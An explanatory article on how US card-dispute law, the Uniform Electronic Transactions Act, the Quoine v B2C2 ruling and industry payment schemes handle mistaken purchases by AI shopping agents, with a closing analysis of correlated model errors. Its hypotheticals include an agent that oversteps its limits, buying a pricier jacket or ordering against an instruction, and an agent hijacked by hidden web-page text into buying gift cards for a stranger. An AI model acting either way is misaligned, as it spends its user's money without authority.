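# Can refunds, chargebacks and other ways of undoing mistakes cope with errors made by AI agents at scale?

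## What are refunds, chargebacks and trade cancellations, and what were they built for?

Refunds, chargebacks and trade cancellations reverse completed transactions. In a refund, the seller gives the money back. In a chargeback, the buyer's bank takes a card payment back from the seller, whether or not the seller agrees. In a trade cancellation, an exchange voids a trade because its price was plainly wrong, as when a share that sold for $40 a minute earlier sells for one cent. A rollback is similar, but for software: it returns a system to an earlier recorded state. All of these are correction systems, meaning institutions or mechanisms that reverse a mistaken act or make up for the damage.

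People built refunds, chargebacks and trade cancellations mostly with human mistakes in mind. Companies now also sell AI agents, which are systems that use tools to browse, pay, write files and send messages for a person or organisation, called the agent's principal. An agent can order the wrong thing, much as its principal can. But a million people may rely on the same agent, which can then make the same mistake for many of them in one afternoon. A dishonest principal can also use agents to claim refunds that nobody owes. Whether correction systems can cope with this depends on what their designers assumed. Card payments are the best place to look for these assumptions, because US law sets out the procedure in unusual detail.

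### Restoration, compensation, finality and the undo window

Some corrections are restoration, which puts things back exactly as they were. A cashier who scans a carton of milk twice can do this by voiding the second entry before the customer pays. Most corrections are compensation, which makes up for an error with some further act, usually a payment, but still leaves a difference. A florist who delivers wedding flowers two days after the wedding can refund the full price, but the couple will still have married without flowers. A card refund is usually compensation too, even though the same sum returns to the same account, because the buyer has waited and the seller has paid for postage and handling. People who call an error "reversible" may mean either kind of correction, and the two are worth very different amounts to the person affected.

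Finality is the point after which nobody can reverse a payment or trade without the recipient's consent or a court order. Cash payments are final as soon as the seller takes the money, but card payments become final only after months. Until then, sellers risk losing the money for goods they have already shipped.

The undo window is the time within which someone must notice an error and report it. If a shop accepts returns for thirty days, a customer who first opens the box on day thirty-one and finds a faulty kettle has no right to send it back. Whether an error can be undone therefore depends on both the length of the window and whether anyone checks for errors before it closes.

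### One disputed purchase, step by step

Suppose a woman in Ohio orders a $240 office chair online on 3 March, pays by credit card, and the chair never comes. Three firms besides the merchant are involved. The issuer is her bank, the acquirer is the merchant's bank, and the card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, carries messages and money between the two banks and sets rules that both must follow. Within a few days of the order, the issuer has paid the acquirer and the acquirer has paid the merchant, less fees. The cardholder hasn't paid anyone yet, but she owes the issuer $240.

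She can ask the merchant for a refund, and if the merchant agrees, it bears the cost. Under Regulation Z, the US federal rule on consumer credit, a cardholder whose goods did not arrive as agreed can also go straight to the issuer without asking the merchant first. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, publishes the official wording and commentary in *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution*. Once the issuer receives her written notice, and until it decides, she need not pay the $240 or any finance charge on it, and the issuer may not try to collect the money or report her as delinquent for withholding it. The issuer may also post a provisional credit, a temporary correction to her account, but Regulation Z does not require this. At this stage the issuer has paid for the chair but cannot bill anyone for it.

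Regulation Z governs what the issuer owes the cardholder, while the networks' private rulebooks govern how the issuer gets its money back. These rulebooks differ in detail but follow a common pattern. The issuer files a chargeback with a code for the reason, and the network takes $240 from the acquirer. The acquirer then takes it from the merchant, usually with a fee. The merchant bears the loss unless it has gone bankrupt or disappeared, in which case the acquirer does.

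The merchant can accept the chargeback or send a rebuttal, called representment. For a missing chair, the obvious evidence is a courier's record of delivery to the right address. The acquirer forwards the rebuttal, and depending on the network and the type of dispute, the $240 may return to the merchant's side while the issuer reviews it. If the evidence persuades the issuer, the cardholder owes the $240 again. If not, the banks exchange one more round of arguments, after which either can ask the network to arbitrate. The network decides from the documents. The losing bank pays the disputed sum plus fees that can exceed $240, so few small disputes get that far.

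An acquirer that loses a dispute charges the amount to its merchant, but an issuer that loses may no longer be able to charge it to the cardholder. According to the CFPB commentary, once the deadline for deciding has passed, the issuer cannot take back a credit it has given, even if new evidence shows that there was no error, so an issuer that loses the dispute after that deadline bears the loss itself.

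Losses from fraud follow the same path and tend to fall on the merchant. Ben Leventhal, who runs a restaurant rewards company, told a conference panel in June 2026 that merchants bear the risk in most card sales made without the physical card (Kahn, 2026, *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them*).

### Why the law created these rights

Congress wrote the credit card procedure into the Fair Credit Billing Act of 1974. The Act's provisions show that Congress wanted to protect customers who complained in writing about a wrong charge, got no answer, were billed again with interest, and then had their credit records damaged. The Act requires the creditor to acknowledge the customer's letter and decide the complaint within fixed time limits. The statute, which OpenJurist's *15 USC 1666* reproduces, sets these limits, and Regulation Z repeats them.

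The Electronic Fund Transfer Act followed in 1978, when cash machines and debit cards were spreading. A credit card customer can refuse to pay during a dispute, but a debit card customer can't, because the money leaves the account at once. The Act therefore requires a bank that cannot decide quickly to put the money back while it investigates. Regulation E implements the Act, and the CFPB's *§ 1005.11 Procedures for resolving errors* gives the text of this rule.

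| | Credit cards (Regulation Z) | Debit cards and electronic transfers (Regulation E) |
|---|---|---|
| Form of notice | Written | Spoken or written |
| Notice must arrive | Within 60 days after the issuer sends the first statement showing the error | Within 60 days after the bank sends the first statement showing the error |
| First deadline | Acknowledge within 30 days | Decide within 10 business days (20 for new accounts) |
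| Final deadline | Two complete billing cycles, and never more than 90 days | 45 days if the bank gives provisional credit; 90 days for purchases at a merchant's terminal, transfers begun outside the US and new accounts |
| The money meanwhile | The customer may withhold the disputed amount | A bank that needs longer must credit the account within the first deadline and give the customer full use of the funds |
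| If the bank finds an error | Credit the account before the final deadline | Correct the account within one business day and report within three |

Together, these limits allow nearly five months to pass between the order and the decision. If the charge for the missing chair first appears on a statement of 28 March, the buyer's notice can arrive as late as 27 May. On a monthly billing cycle, the issuer then has until about 28 July to decide.

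The two regulations also cover different mistakes. Regulation Z counts late delivery, the wrong quantity and the wrong address as billing errors, but excludes complaints about the quality of goods the customer has accepted. The errors listed in Regulation E all concern the transfer of money, not the goods bought. If the buyer had paid for her chair by debit card, its failure to arrive would not have counted as an error under Regulation E, and she would have had to rely on the card network's dispute rules, which go further than the law. Both regulations cover unauthorised payments, but it is contested whether a purchase by an AI agent can count as one.

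### What the design takes for granted

No statute lists the assumptions behind these procedures, so they are inferred here from the wording. At least five seem to matter once agents do the buying.

One assumption is that errors are rare and unrelated. Regulation E extends a bank's deadlines for new accounts, transfers begun outside the US and debit purchases at a merchant's terminal, but not for a surge in claims. A bank has the same ten business days whether it receives fifty notices on a Monday or fifty thousand. This is reasonable if claims arrive steadily, because the bank can hire for the average week. But correlated errors, which share a cause, arrive together, and a bank's correction capacity (how many errors it can put right in a given time) does not rise to meet them. Some institutions already miss the deadlines. *Error Resolution Under Regulation E*, an article in the Federal Reserve's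 *Consumer Compliance Outlook*, describes cases in which examiners found investigations running past ten business days with no provisional credit, or with late credit.

The rules also depend on a person noticing the error in time. Regulation E's procedures start when the customer gives notice and, according to the CFPB commentary, do not apply when the bank discovers and corrects the error itself. The sixty-day limit runs from the statement because that is what the customer reads. The notice must explain, as far as the customer can, what went wrong. These rules suit a household where the person who checks the statement also did the shopping and remembers it.

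Dispute rules also rely on most customers being honest, because they keep disputing a charge easy and inexpensive. An issuer may ask for a police report, but it may not automatically reject a claim because the customer refuses to file one, and it may not demand a statement under penalty of perjury. Regulation E's commentary warns banks against fees that would deter customers from reporting errors in good faith. Under both regulations, the bank may pay a claim without investigating it. These provisions help dishonest customers as much as honest ones, and banks and merchants can afford the resulting losses as long as few customers are dishonest.

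The fourth assumption is solvency. In the chair example, each step passes the loss to the next party, which must be able to pay it. An acquirer can absorb the loss from one failed furniture shop, but it would have more difficulty if the chargebacks themselves bankrupted that shop and many others in the same month.

Finally, the procedures treat each case alone. For a charge that the customer calls unauthorised, the CFPB commentary suggests that the issuer compare it with her earlier purchases, check where the goods went, compare signatures and ask what she knows about the person who used the card. Every step on that list concerns the one customer. None sends the investigator to find out whether other customers have reported the same thing. Ten thousand identical complaints would, on the face of it, call for ten thousand investigations. An issuer could escape by paying them all unexamined,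 which the rules allow, but then it would lean entirely on the claimants' honesty. (Stock exchanges have rules of their own for voiding many trades at once.)

### How agents buy in late 2026

Agents strain these assumptions only if they buy things. By December 2026 they do, though it is hard to tell on what scale, and in the leading consumer products a person approves each payment.

Meta's agent, Muse, has the larger published count. Mark Zuckerberg said on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*), and by 9 November the figure had passed 11 million (Ingham, 2026, *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks*). Under a September agreement, Muse can pay at stores across the e-commerce platform Shopify through its checkout system, Shop Pay (Albu, 2026, *Meta partners with Shopify to bring Shop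 Pay checkout to Muse AI*). Neither account figure shows how many people let Muse pay for anything. Demand was high enough for Zuckerberg to get the payments company Stripe to raise credit limits (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*), which is an indirect sign that a good number do.

OpenAI's agents, called Dots, work inside ChatGPT. On 2 December OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. Personal accounts had previously needed the $100 plan, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026). ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (OpenAI, 2026). That number is a poor guide to how many people buy through Dots, because Dots pay through Wallet, which is open only to US subscribers on the Plus and Pro plans, according to *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus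 users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026).

A Wallet purchase uses the ordinary card system. The user adds a card once. Before each purchase, she sees the items, the total and the card, and approves with a face or fingerprint scan, which creates a record of what she allowed. The card network then issues a stand-in card number, so neither the agent nor the merchant sees the real one. Constantin (2026) describes these steps in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* and adds that the card keeps its protections for eligible disputes, such as a defective item, and that the merchant still handles returns. Disputes over what Dots buy will therefore go to the same issuers, under the same deadlines, as the dispute over the chair. Meta's Muse also requires a separate approval before each payment, even when the shopper has connected the store and saved a payment method, according to GeekRadar's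 *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026).

Growth has not been smooth. OpenAI offered Instant Checkout, which let users buy inside the chat, but later moved away from it. At the panel Kahn covered, Melissa Bridgeford, whose company makes shopping agents, said the change led Walmart and other early retail partners to pull out. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) probably describes the same episode when it reports that one large assistant scaled back checkout in the chat in March and sent buyers to merchants' own sites.

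Many of those sites are hard for agents to use. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues tested 555 merchant sites with automated visitors that identified themselves as automated, and at 105 of the sites the visitors could not read the home page. Amazon stops outside agents from buying on its platform, and United Airlines said in November that it would block them from booking tickets. Even when an agent can use a site, a fraud filter may decline a legitimate purchase, a risk that Pogorelec (2026) stresses in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*. Most consumers also say they do not trust AI enough to let it spend their money, Sataua (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out*.

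For now, the main human check comes before the payment, and it should catch a wrong total or an obviously wrong item. It will help less when the merchant never made the terms clear. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues describe a resort whose page gave a nightly rate and said it included a mandatory charge but did not mention tax, so an agent with a fixed budget could not tell whether the stay was affordable. Of 330 online stores in the same project, only 18 published enough for the researchers to work out the full price.

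Agents have also begun to request refunds. According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot can detect that a television its user bought is now $300 cheaper, check the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, start a refund request.

The approval step may not last. Constantin reports that OpenAI expects users to eventually hand purchases over to their agents entirely, within limits the users set on spending, categories or time periods. Nobody would then notice a mistaken order until someone opened the parcel or read the card statement.

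## Can a purchase be reversed when an agent made the mistake?

An agent's mistaken purchase can often be reversed, but usually because the shop accepts returns rather than because the law entitles the buyer to a refund. US payment law protects buyers well when their cards are stolen or their goods never arrive, but much less when their own agent buys the wrong thing from an honest shop.

How much it offers depends on what went wrong. Suppose a man in Denver has saved a card with a shopping agent that no longer asks him to approve each purchase, and he needs a jacket. He could end up with a charge he objects to in four ways:

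- **The agent is hijacked.** He asks for a waterproof jacket under $150. A web page that the agent reads contains hidden text telling it to buy $500 of gift cards and email the codes to a stranger, and it does.
- **The agent exceeds its instructions.** He makes the same request, and the agent buys a jacket for $400.
- **The agent misreads a vague instruction.** He asks for "a good jacket for my trip". The trip is to Lisbon in May, and the agent buys a ski jacket.
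- **The agent does as it was told.** It buys exactly the jacket he described, and he dislikes it once he has it on.

The hijacking resembles theft, and he can dispute the charge as unauthorised. If he simply dislikes the jacket, he depends on the shop's return policy. The $400 jacket and the ski jacket are harder cases because the agent, not the shop, made the mistake.

### Who had authority to pay

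Under Regulation Z, the CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* defines unauthorised use of a credit card as use by someone other than the cardholder who has no actual, implied or apparent authority, where the cardholder receives no benefit. State or other applicable law determines whether the user had authority.

*The Next AI Frontier*, by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, sketches how these ideas might apply to agents. An instruction to buy two concert tickets at up to $400 each would give the agent express authority. A standing request for the usual groceries every Sunday would give it implied authority to settle the details. As of October 2025, courts had not yet applied the common law of agency to autonomous AI systems.

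Apparent authority, by contrast, exists when a person's conduct leads others to reasonably believe that someone else may act for him, even if he never gave permission. In a federal appeals case on FindLaw, both sides agreed that a person named Moore had neither actual nor implied authority to use a company's American Express card. The court still had to consider whether Moore had apparent authority, because that alone would have made the charges authorised. A cardholder who has let an agent buy from the same shop for months might face the same question.

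A cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use of the card, and nothing if the unauthorised user ordered online with only the card number and other details printed on the card.

For debit cards, a transfer is unauthorised under Regulation E if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit, according to the CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*. This test does not include apparent authority, which seems to favour the consumer. But the definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer furnished an "access device", meaning a card, a code or another means of reaching the account, until the consumer tells the bank that this person may no longer make transfers.

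Handing over access therefore weakens the case of the man with the $400 jacket. The official comments on both regulations discuss a customer who lets a relative or co-worker use a card, and that person then goes beyond what the customer allowed. Under Regulation Z the cardholder is liable for the purchases, and under Regulation E the consumer is "fully liable". If the man tells the bank, he stops being liable for later purchases, but he does not get the $400 back.

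The account holder would probably gain nothing by objecting that an agent is not a relative. Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, and software is neither. But if the agent is merely his tool, he made the purchase himself, and if the "person" is the company that runs the agent, he gave that company access to his account.

A cardholder who forbade any purchase has a better case. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one anyway. On a credit card, the user can argue that the comment about exceeding authority covers only people the cardholder allowed to make purchases, and that he allowed none here. The issuer would point to the saved card and any earlier orders. On a debit card, his argument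 is weaker because the exclusion depends on whether he handed over access, whatever he said afterwards. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a November report on a banking conference, also notes that credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds for dispute.

The answer is different when fraud is involved, because Regulation Z's comments treat a purchase as unauthorised if someone obtained the card, "or otherwise initiated the transaction", through fraud or robbery. That wording fits a hijacked agent well, since the attacker initiated the purchase by deceit without obtaining the card.

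Regulation E's comment is narrower and covers a person who obtained the access device from the consumer by fraud or robbery. The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* add that a consumer who was tricked into sharing account information has not "furnished" an access device. In the gift card example, however, the consumer willingly gave the agent access, and the attacker tricked the agent rather than the consumer. A bank could argue that the exclusion applies. The consumer seems to have the stronger argument, since the attacker initiated the transfer and the consumer gave the attacker nothing, but he would be relying on a text whose drafters had people in mind.

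At least one large issuer, JPMorgan Chase, is blocking agents from shopping with credit cards that customers have given them, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026).

### When the shop did nothing wrong

A vague instruction gives an agent room to choose, so a poor choice is usually still authorised. The man who receives the ski jacket could try a merchandise dispute instead. Regulation Z lets a cardholder raise against the card issuer most of the claims and defences he has against the merchant. He can also withhold what he still owes for the purchase while the dispute is open. He must first try in good faith to settle with the merchant, and the purchase must generally exceed $50 and have taken place in his home state or within 100 miles of his address. State law decides where an online purchase took place.

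These limits hardly matter here, because the rule only carries over claims that would succeed against the merchant. The shop advertised a ski jacket and sent one when the agent ordered it. A merchandise dispute would work only if the shop had sent something other than what the agent ordered.

The remaining option is the shop's return policy. US federal law gives online shoppers no general right to return goods just because they have changed their minds, so the shop sets the terms. Many shops take back an unworn jacket, but few take back a used gift card, a custom-made sofa or a ticket to a past concert.

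| What went wrong | Most likely remedy | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Someone hijacked the agent | Unauthorised-use claim | On a debit card, the bank may say the customer gave the agent access |
| The agent exceeded its instructions | Merchant's return policy | The customer is usually liable for someone he allowed to pay |
| The agent misread a vague instruction | Merchant's return policy | The agent had authority, and the merchant sent what it ordered |
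| The customer regrets the purchase | Merchant's return policy, or none | Nobody made an error |

### The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a US model law, covers errors in automated transactions and at first seems as if it might help the man in Denver. Every state except New York has adopted it, as has the District of Columbia, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* concludes that it applies to purchases by AI agents.

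Its first effect is to make those purchases binding. Under Ohio's version, which appears in Trellis' *Automated transaction contracts terms*, two parties' electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents did or reviewed the terms, so a buyer can't get out of the contract simply because he never saw the order.

Section 10, as it appears in the West Virginia Legislature's *§39A-1-10. Effect of change or error*, lets people escape the consequences of an error "made by the individual" while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, if that agent gave them no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. Law Insider's *Common use of Electronic agent Clause in Contracts* quotes Maine's version, under which the individual must also notify the other party promptly on learning of the error and take reasonable steps to return what they received. The Act also requires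 that the individual has not used or benefited from what they received.

Read literally, section 10(2) protects people only against their own mistakes when they deal with someone else's machine. That fits a shopper who types 100 instead of 10 into a shop's automated order form and gets no chance to check the total. Even that shopper would lose the protection if the shop's system showed a confirmation screen. The section doesn't fit the man in Denver, whose own agent made the error.

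Another rule in Section 10 might help in a few cases. If the parties agreed on a security procedure for detecting transmission errors and only one of them followed it, that party can avoid the effect of an error that the other would have caught by following it too. A buyer and a shop could in principle agree that the shop will check each order against the buyer's recorded spending limit. Without such an agreement, the outcome under the Act depends on the parties' contract and other law, including the ordinary law of mistake.

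### Quoine v B2C2

The law of mistake usually depends on what one person knew about another's error. When two programs make a contract without their owners' involvement, it isn't obvious whose knowledge counts. The Singapore Court of Appeal addressed this question in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), after a cryptocurrency exchange cancelled 13 trades. The case does not bind American courts and involved no AI, but the majority and the dissenting judge gave quite different answers.

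Quoine ran the exchange and was also its main market-maker, constantly posting offers to buy and sell so that other users had someone to trade with. It made about 98% of the market-making trades. A program set its offers by copying prices from other exchanges. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to make matching changes to this program, which lost access to outside prices and stopped posting new offers to trade ether for bitcoin. Over the next six days the existing offers dwindled.

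Two users, Pulsar Trading Capital and Yu Tomita, had borrowed ether from Quoine. On 19 April, with few offers left, the exchange's software calculated that they might be unable to repay. It automatically placed orders to buy ether for them at the best available price.

The best available price came from B2C2, a trading company. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had written software that set B2C2's prices based on the offers already on the exchange. He had given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, to use when there were too few offers. The two programs traded 13 times at 9.99999 or 10 bitcoin per ether, roughly 250 times the market rate of about 0.04. B2C2 received about 3,093 bitcoin for about 309 ether, which was worth some 12 bitcoin at the market rate. Pulsar and Tomita did not have that much bitcoin, so their balances went negative.

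Boonen noticed the next morning and emailed Quoine's support team at 6.15 to report a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine cancelled the trades that day and restored every balance to its earlier figure. This was about as good as a correction gets, because someone noticed within hours and the exchange held both sides' accounts.

B2C2 sued and won its claim for breach of contract. Under Quoine's terms, a filled order was "irreversible". Quoine said in a separate risk statement on its website that it might cancel trades made at an aberrant price, but the courts held that no express or implied term gave it the right to cancel these trades.

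Quoine also argued that the trades were void because Pulsar and Tomita had made them by mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew of the mistake. A court can also set a contract aside if the other party ought to have known and behaved unconscionably. Quoine argued that nobody would have agreed to such a price if the traders had met face to face just before the deal.

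The majority rejected this as artificial. The parties had chosen to trade through programs and had not agreed to a final check of the results. Both programs were deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output, so the majority assessed the knowledge of Boonen, who had programmed the seller's software. It asked whether he had known, or ought to have known, that only a mistaken party would accept his fallback price, and whether he had meant to exploit that. His knowledge counted from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place, so a programmer who discovers a mistake and lets his software keep running to profit from it cannot claim ignorance.

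Boonen passed this test. The trial judge had found that he chose the price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and that he thought such a trade unlikely. The majority also held that Pulsar and Tomita were mistaken in assuming that the exchange would work properly, not about the terms of the trades.

Lord Mance dissented. He agreed there was no mistake about a term, but would have set the trades aside under the court's power to prevent unfairness. In his view, the majority's approach required Boonen to foresee a particular breakdown, or to know in advance that every possible trade at his price would be a mistake. Lord Mance, who described computers as "outworkers, not overlords", would have asked instead what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought. Boonen's email made that easy to answer. Nobody else had yet acquired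 an interest in the bitcoin, and reversing the trades would have cost B2C2 only a windfall.

The difference could matter for AI agents. Suppose an agent orders 400 office chairs for a one-bedroom flat and the shop's software accepts the order. Under the majority's approach, a court would ask whether the shop's programmers had expected such mistakes and planned to profit from them, which they almost certainly had not. Under Lord Mance's approach, the court would ask whether any reasonable furniture seller who saw the order would have recognised an error. The buyer would then have a good chance of success if he acted before the shop had spent money on the order. Neither approach helps with the $400 jacket, because many people buy jackets at that price on purpose.

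It's also unclear whether the majority's rule extends to AI agents. The majority tied its reasoning to deterministic programs, but an agent built on a language model can respond differently to the same request, and no programmer decided which jacket it should buy. The trial judge had expected the law to develop further for computers that could be said to have a mind of their own. Lord Mance's test is easier to apply to agents because it doesn't depend on what a programmer was thinking. But it makes contracts less certain, and someone has to judge each disputed order.

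Quoine's quick reversal was the breach for which it was liable. By the time of the trial, bitcoin's price had risen so much that handing back the coins would have caused Quoine substantial hardship, so the judge refused to order their return. The court instead awarded B2C2 damages and left the amount to be decided later.

### Signed records of what the user wanted

Much of the payments industry's effort has gone into proving what the user asked for. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) does this with "mandates", records that are digitally signed so that others can check who signed them and whether anyone has altered them since. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, an Intent Mandate records the user's instructions, such as a price limit, preferred merchants and whether the purchase must be refundable. A Cart Mandate then confirms the particular purchase, either because the user approved it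 or because the agent acted within the limits already set.

The Intent Mandate for the man in Denver might read "waterproof jacket, no more than $150, refundable". If the agent then paid $400, anyone comparing the two records could see the discrepancy. Without such a record, each company sees only its own part of the purchase. In Fortune's example of the shirt, the retailer has an order from the user's account, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate. The retailer may have received a valid access token that the user approved weeks earlier, while the instruction never left the provider's system.

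*Fortune*'s article argues that a fuller system would link the user's account, the agent and the task, set limits for that task, connect the records of all the companies involved, and make later changes detectable. It would also check each action against the limits before the agent took it. This check would probably help the user most, because it would block a purchase outside the limits before it needed to be reversed.

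Even a perfect record does not determine who bears the loss, and it may hurt the customer's case. If the mandates prove that he let the agent make purchases and that it exceeded his limit, they prove the facts that make him liable under the comments to Regulations E and Z. To avoid the loss, he would need some other rule or promise that puts it on the agent's provider, the bank or the shop.

Mandates help even less with vague instructions. The software has to turn "a good jacket for my trip" into terms that other systems can check, such as a price and a product category. The user may approve those terms without noticing that they leave out the weather in Lisbon, and the ski jacket would then match the signed record.

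The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would partly address the problem of records. It would generally require certain agents that act for users to keep real-time records of what they do, and would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to identify or develop ways to verify that a user had delegated authority. According to *Fortune*, the bill does not expressly require a chain of evidence across all the companies involved in a purchase.

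### Who has promised to pay

In April 2026, American Express promised to protect customers from charges caused by the errors of registered agents. Luke Gebb, its head of global innovation, told Digital Commerce 360 (2026) that the industry had not worked out what to do when the agent, rather than the cardholder or merchant, made the mistake. American Express said it would support both the cardholder and the merchant in such cases.

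American Express is unusually well placed to make this promise because, as it explained in the announcement, it acts as issuer, network and acquirer in its own system. On other networks, a similar promise might need agreement among several companies, each of which would prefer someone else to bear the loss.

American Express' *The next generation of commerce* sets out the conditions of the promise. The promise covers US credit cards that American Express itself issues. The agent must be registered, use the company's developer kit, and have sent American Express a statement, authenticated by the customer, of the purchase the customer wanted. Gebb gave This Week in Fintech the example of a customer who wants a flight once the price drops below a certain level. The agent shares that intent with American Express, which stores it and uses it to help decide whether to approve the payment. Begeek's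 *Achats par IA* (2026) describes the same system as a way of checking the customer's intent before the agent pays.

American Express treats a purchase as an error if it departs from the recorded intent. The customer must first start a return with the merchant if possible. American Express will then cover the full price and other reasonable costs that follow directly from the error. It may refuse if the request was subjective, and gives "best" and "really nice" as examples.

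The man with the $400 jacket would therefore have a good claim if he had used a registered agent, but the man with the ski jacket probably would not. The promise fills the gap that Regulation Z leaves when an agent exceeds a clear limit, but buyers who gave vague instructions or regret the purchase still have to rely on the shop's return policy.

In the spring of 2026 the company's terms still described this cover as something it would offer "in the future". The company has since launched its first integration with an agent. Apetrei (2026) reported on 4 December, in *ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders*, that American Express and OpenAI had begun extending ChatGPT Wallet from Pro subscribers to eligible Plus subscribers with American Express cards. If the cart that a Wallet user approves counts as her intent, an agent that buys its contents has made no error under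 the terms, even if the agent put the wrong jacket in the cart.

Visa and Mastercard have concentrated on identifying agents. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explains that Visa's framework gives agents credentials that banks can verify when they approve a payment, while Mastercard's Agent Tokens link an agent to a customer's account and to the instructions the customer authorised. These tools help merchants distinguish a customer's agent from a malicious bot. The firm mentions no rule in either system for who bears the loss when a properly identified agent buys the wrong thing.

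Both networks also have "zero liability" rules, which protect cardholders from unauthorised charges under certain conditions. A merchant can defeat a chargeback based on a claim that a charge was unauthorised by showing that the payment was properly authorised and authenticated. Better identification gives merchants more of that evidence, so it could shift some losses from merchants back to issuers or cardholders without anyone having decided that they should pay for an agent's mistake.

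Agents' providers could also bear the losses. At the November conference that PYMNTS covered, an enforcement attorney from New York said they should do so when their software exceeds its instructions. That would put the cost on the company best able to fix the software, but one faulty update could leave a single provider owing money to many customers at once. American Express can limit its exposure to claims on that scale because its terms allow it to suspend or restrict purchases by agents at any time.

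## Why would the mistakes of many agents come at the same time?

When a provider updates its shopping agent, the agent changes for every customer at once, so mistakes caused by a faulty update tend to arrive together. Errors can also share a source in the underlying model, in a tool, data feed or web page that many agents use, or in the behaviour of other agents. At large volumes, even a very weak correlation between errors can produce big bursts of them.

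### What a small correlation does to a million purchases

Suppose one assistant makes 1 million purchases a day and gets 0.5% of them wrong. These figures are invented, and so are the correlations below. The assistant makes 5,000 mistakes on an average day, but the total varies. The usual measure of that spread is the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. The variance of the number of errors is:

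N · p · (1 − p) · [1 + (N − 1) · ρ]

N is the number of purchases, p is the probability that any one of them goes wrong, and 1 − p is the probability that it goes right. The correlation between errors in any two purchases is ρ (rho). It is 0 if an error in one doesn't change the chance of an error in the other, and 1 if the two always succeed or fail together. The formula assumes that p is the same for every purchase and ρ is the same for every pair.

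The part before the bracket is the variance if all errors are independent. The bracket accounts for the correlation between errors in each pair of purchases. A million purchases form about 500 billion pairs, so a tiny correlation within each pair adds a lot to the variance.

With ρ at 0, the variance is 4,975 and the standard deviation is about 71. Nearly every day would bring between 4,800 and 5,200 errors, and a company could hire enough staff to handle them. With ρ at 0.01, the standard deviation is about 7,050, or about 100 times as large. The average is still 5,000, and errors can't fall below zero, so a spread this wide means many ordinary days and a few with far more errors. For example, the assistant might make about 4,000 errors on 49 days out of 50 and about 54,000 on the fiftieth.

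It might also make about 4,800 errors on 999 days out of 1,000 and about 228,000 on the last one. Both patterns have the same average and the same ρ, so you can't tell from ρ alone how bad the worst day could be. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, similarly proves that two groups of models can match in accuracy and in pairwise correlation and still differ in how often every model fails on the same question. Chen also tested 67 models on 330 maths problems. All 67 failed on the same 5.2% of the problems, about 2.5 times the rate the pairwise correlations predicted, although this result rests on only 17 problems.

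### The same model

Relying on one system was a known risk before AI agents. Farmers who all plant the same variety can lose their crops to one disease, and computer security researchers have long warned of a similar risk when many computers run the same software. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) starts from this idea and adds that a shared algorithm can make decisions worse even when nothing unusual happens.

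In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms hire one candidate each, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. If both use the algorithm, the second firm has to take the next name on the same list, so the same mistakes can affect both hires. Its own evaluator would have ranked the candidates independently. They prove that, under two fairly intuitive conditions, some algorithms are accurate enough that each firm prefers them whatever the other does, but not accurate enough to make up for the lost independence. Both firms would then hire better people on average if neither used the algorithm.

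Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. Both papers study the quality of decisions, not their timing. But the incentive probably carries over to shopping, because each customer has a reason to pick the most accurate assistant and no reason to care that the errors it makes for her will then coincide with everyone else's.

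Customers who used different models would be safer only if those models made different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Guessing at random among each question's three wrong answers would have produced a match a third of the time. In a second dataset, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

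Newer evidence is mixed on whether stronger models make more similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while 0.1 to 0.3 is typical among human forecasters. Chen found lower correlations, from 0.38 to 0.46, among 15 models from nine providers. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) suggests that stronger models err less alike. Across 62 tasks, the errors of the two best models had a correlation of only 0.12, while those of the weaker models averaged 0.90.

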